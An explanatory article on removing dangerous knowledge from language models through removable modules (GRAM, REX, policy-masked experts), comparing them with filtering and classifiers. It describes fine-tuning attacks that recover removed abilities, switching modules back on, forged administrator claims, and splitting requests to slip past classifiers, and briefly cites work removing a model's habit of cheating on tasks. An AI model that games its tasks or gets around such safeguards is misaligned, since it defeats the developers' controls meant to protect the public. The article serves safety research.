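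A model that was never trained on virology papers still predicts much of the text in one correctly, because it has learned English and general science. A model's score on a subject therefore never falls to zero when the subject is removed, and a compute ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology. The useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

The ratio also shows the effect of each of GRAM's two probabilities. In small models trained on children's stories, raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 made the core learn from all of the restricted text. This raised the average ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for subjects with their modules on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 for subjects with their modules off. When the core never trained alongside a module ($p_{\text{cr}} = 0$), its ratio on general text was 0.98 with no module on and 0.87 with one on. When it always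 trained alongside one, it came to depend on the modules, and its ratio without them fell to 0.79.

### What GRAM kept and removed

The main models had 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million on each subject. The researchers compared five versions, one with all the modules off and four with a single module on. GRAM produced all five in one training run, with the same computation as the baseline. Producing them by filtering required training five models, with five times the computation.

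GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models on general text, on the subject each version was meant to keep, and on the subjects it was meant to lose. To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each version on about 0.5 million tokens from each missing subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of unlearning with MaxEnt.

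The story models show the same pattern. Fine-tuning raised the ratio for missing topics from 0.766 to 0.855 with GRAM (a recovery share of 0.38), from 0.780 to 0.870 with filtering (0.41), and from 0.840 to 0.983 with MaxEnt (0.89). The filtered models had never seen the topics, so their recovery must be new learning, and GRAM's models recovered no more than that. In one story, a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise. He finds a small glowing alien in the yard when the module for alien encounters is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

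Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training a model on general text alone and then adding a LoRA correction for each subject. With complete labels, this did about as well as GRAM at 800 million parameters. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules running, whereas the LoRA corrections interfered with one another. Because GRAM's four modules work in any combination, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

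GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. The researchers hid the labels of half the training data for models with 400 million parameters. The ratio for the missing subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat the unlabelled text as general. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The researchers had to shrink the modules and the core to get this result. They attribute it to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

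A test with half the labels missing is severe, but it is easy in one respect because the hidden labels covered the same kinds of text as the visible ones. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that use unusual terms. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) got good results with a monitor that had such blind spots, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, they were removing a habit of cheating on tasks rather than knowledge.

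### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the subject to keep. As filtered models grew, they fell further behind the baseline on the missing subjects but stayed close to it on everything else. GRAM's results were similar to theirs. The researchers suspect that a small baseline model mostly learns general features of language from a virology paper, which it could also learn from other texts, while a large one already knows those features and learns the virology itself.

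Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass. The attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which was about 20% of the smallest model's training data on each subject but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. Someone attacking a larger model might well collect more text.

The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter and 5-billion-parameter models only once each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM learned more than intended about the subject it was meant to keep, because the researchers had changed how they combined updates without adjusting another setting to match.

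### Adding removable parts to a finished model

GRAM has to be part of pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move dangerous knowledge into removable parts after pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they used, has 256 experts per layer and runs eight of them for each token, plus one that always runs.

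For each layer, the researchers found the eight experts that the router favoured most for dangerous text compared with ordinary text. They copied these experts and weakened the originals. In further training, dangerous text updated only the copies, while ordinary text ran through and updated only the original experts. Extra penalties trained the router to send dangerous text to the copies. The researchers then removed the copies and used RMU to suppress what was left.

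| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% |
| New experts cut out, no RMU | 62.9% |
| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4% |
| The same model with the experts put back | 80.8% |

Putting the experts back restored nearly the whole score, so they contain enough knowledge to answer the questions. But cutting them out removed only about a third of the original margin above chance, and RMU removed the rest. The finished public model therefore lacks some of the knowledge, but a larger part is still there and only suppressed. The model also scored lower on MMLU, at 77.2% compared with 82.4% for the original.

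Jin and colleagues report that after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score rose only to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%. In this test, they fine-tuned the full model with the new experts in place, then removed those experts. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public model has no such experts to absorb what the model learns. When the researchers fine-tuned the model after removing the experts, it reached 63.0%, a recovery share of 0.60. That is almost exactly its score before RMU, which suggests that fine-tuning reversed the suppression but not the effect of removing the experts. A second model, Intern-S2, showed the same pattern, but the third, Gemma 4, recovered less. The fine-tuning data left out the life sciences, so someone who trained the model on biology could probably recover more.

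### A switch or a deletion

Roland and colleagues showed that a module still in the weights can be switched back on without any training. They multiplied its output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, the compute ratio for virology climbed smoothly to about 0.98, and general performance did not change. A module that is switched off on the developer's server is therefore under access control, and switching it on restores the ability. If the developer deletes the module before releasing the weights, anyone who wants the ability has to train it in again.

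| Who wants the ability | Classifier around a full model | Module off on the server | Module deleted before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with clever prompts | Gets all of it if the classifier misses the request | Gets what the core knows | Gets what the core knows |
| An impostor with an approved account | Gets all of it | Gets all of it | Has nothing to switch on |
| Someone with a copy of the weights | Gets all of it | Gets all of it | Has to retrain the core |

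*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) offers the same choice on a much finer scale. In its one-billion-parameter model, each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles has its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. The developer can stop using an article's combination, which leaves the facts in the weights, or permanently set those neurons to zero. But each neuron serves about 75,000 articles, so zeroing one article's neurons also removes a small part of many other articles' combinations.

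Switching an ability on or off for each user is only as reliable as the software that controls access. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) froze two mixture-of-experts models and added private experts trained to use tools. Software outside the model decides whether a request may use these experts. If it may not, the software removes them from the router's options before the router chooses. Claiming to be an administrator in the prompt does not change the decision, and the software denies access if the permission is missing or garbled.

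No private expert ran in any of the 96 denied cases, which included forged permissions and batches that mixed users with different rights. A similar switch controlled a LoRA correction. In a separate test, the correction still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off. This was only 0.04% of its normal use, but it shows that developers should check which parts ran, not just whether the answers look right.

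Huang and Singh list what must work for their guarantee to hold:

- the service that identifies users
- the code that turns permissions into masks and applies them
- the records showing that the right weights are loaded
- the separation of cached computations, since activations saved from an authorised request could otherwise pass to someone else

They also state that a denied request does not show that the public model lacks the ability. The frozen model may already be able to do much of what the private experts do.

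A developer could avoid most of these risks by running the public service on machines that have no copy of the modules. Thieves who broke into those machines would get only the core. But authorised users would need separate machines, which would reduce the saving.

### Stronger assurance than classifiers?

Roland and colleagues argue that restricting what a model can do gives stronger assurance against jailbreaks than screening its requests and answers. The argument is sound for abilities contained in the module. A classifier has to recognise each dangerous request, and Trajectory Labs got exploits partly by splitting the work into requests that looked acceptable. If the module isn't running, the wording of the request makes no difference. Switching the module off also avoids false alarms, but anyone without it gets the weaker model even for an innocent question about viruses.

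But the argument covers only what is in the module. Roland and colleagues name overlapping abilities as a limit for any method of this kind. They trained their cybersecurity module on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, and the core on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module makes the model worse at predicting such papers, but the compute ratio doesn't show whether it would also stop a capable model from writing an exploit. Cloud and colleagues had hoped that routing could remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they too expected some unavoidable loss of related abilities.

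Shilov and colleagues also expect that a model without its biology part could use facts supplied in the prompt, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could. A classifier could still block such a request.

Roland and colleagues also do not know how later training affects the separation. After pretraining, developers train models extensively to follow instructions and to reason, which might strengthen the separation or weaken it. The results with REX suggest some weakening, because ordinary fine-tuning raised Intern-S2's biology score from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the new experts in place to absorb the knowledge. GRAM separates the subjects from the start, so its separation may last better, but nobody has reported testing this.

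The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers have not tried the method at the scale of the leading models or in a commercial service. They acknowledge that developers may not want the extra complexity. As with filtering, a developer also has to choose the subjects before pretraining, whereas it can add a classifier later. A developer could combine the two methods by keeping virology in a module and using a classifier for dangers it discovers only after training, until it can add a module for them in its next model.
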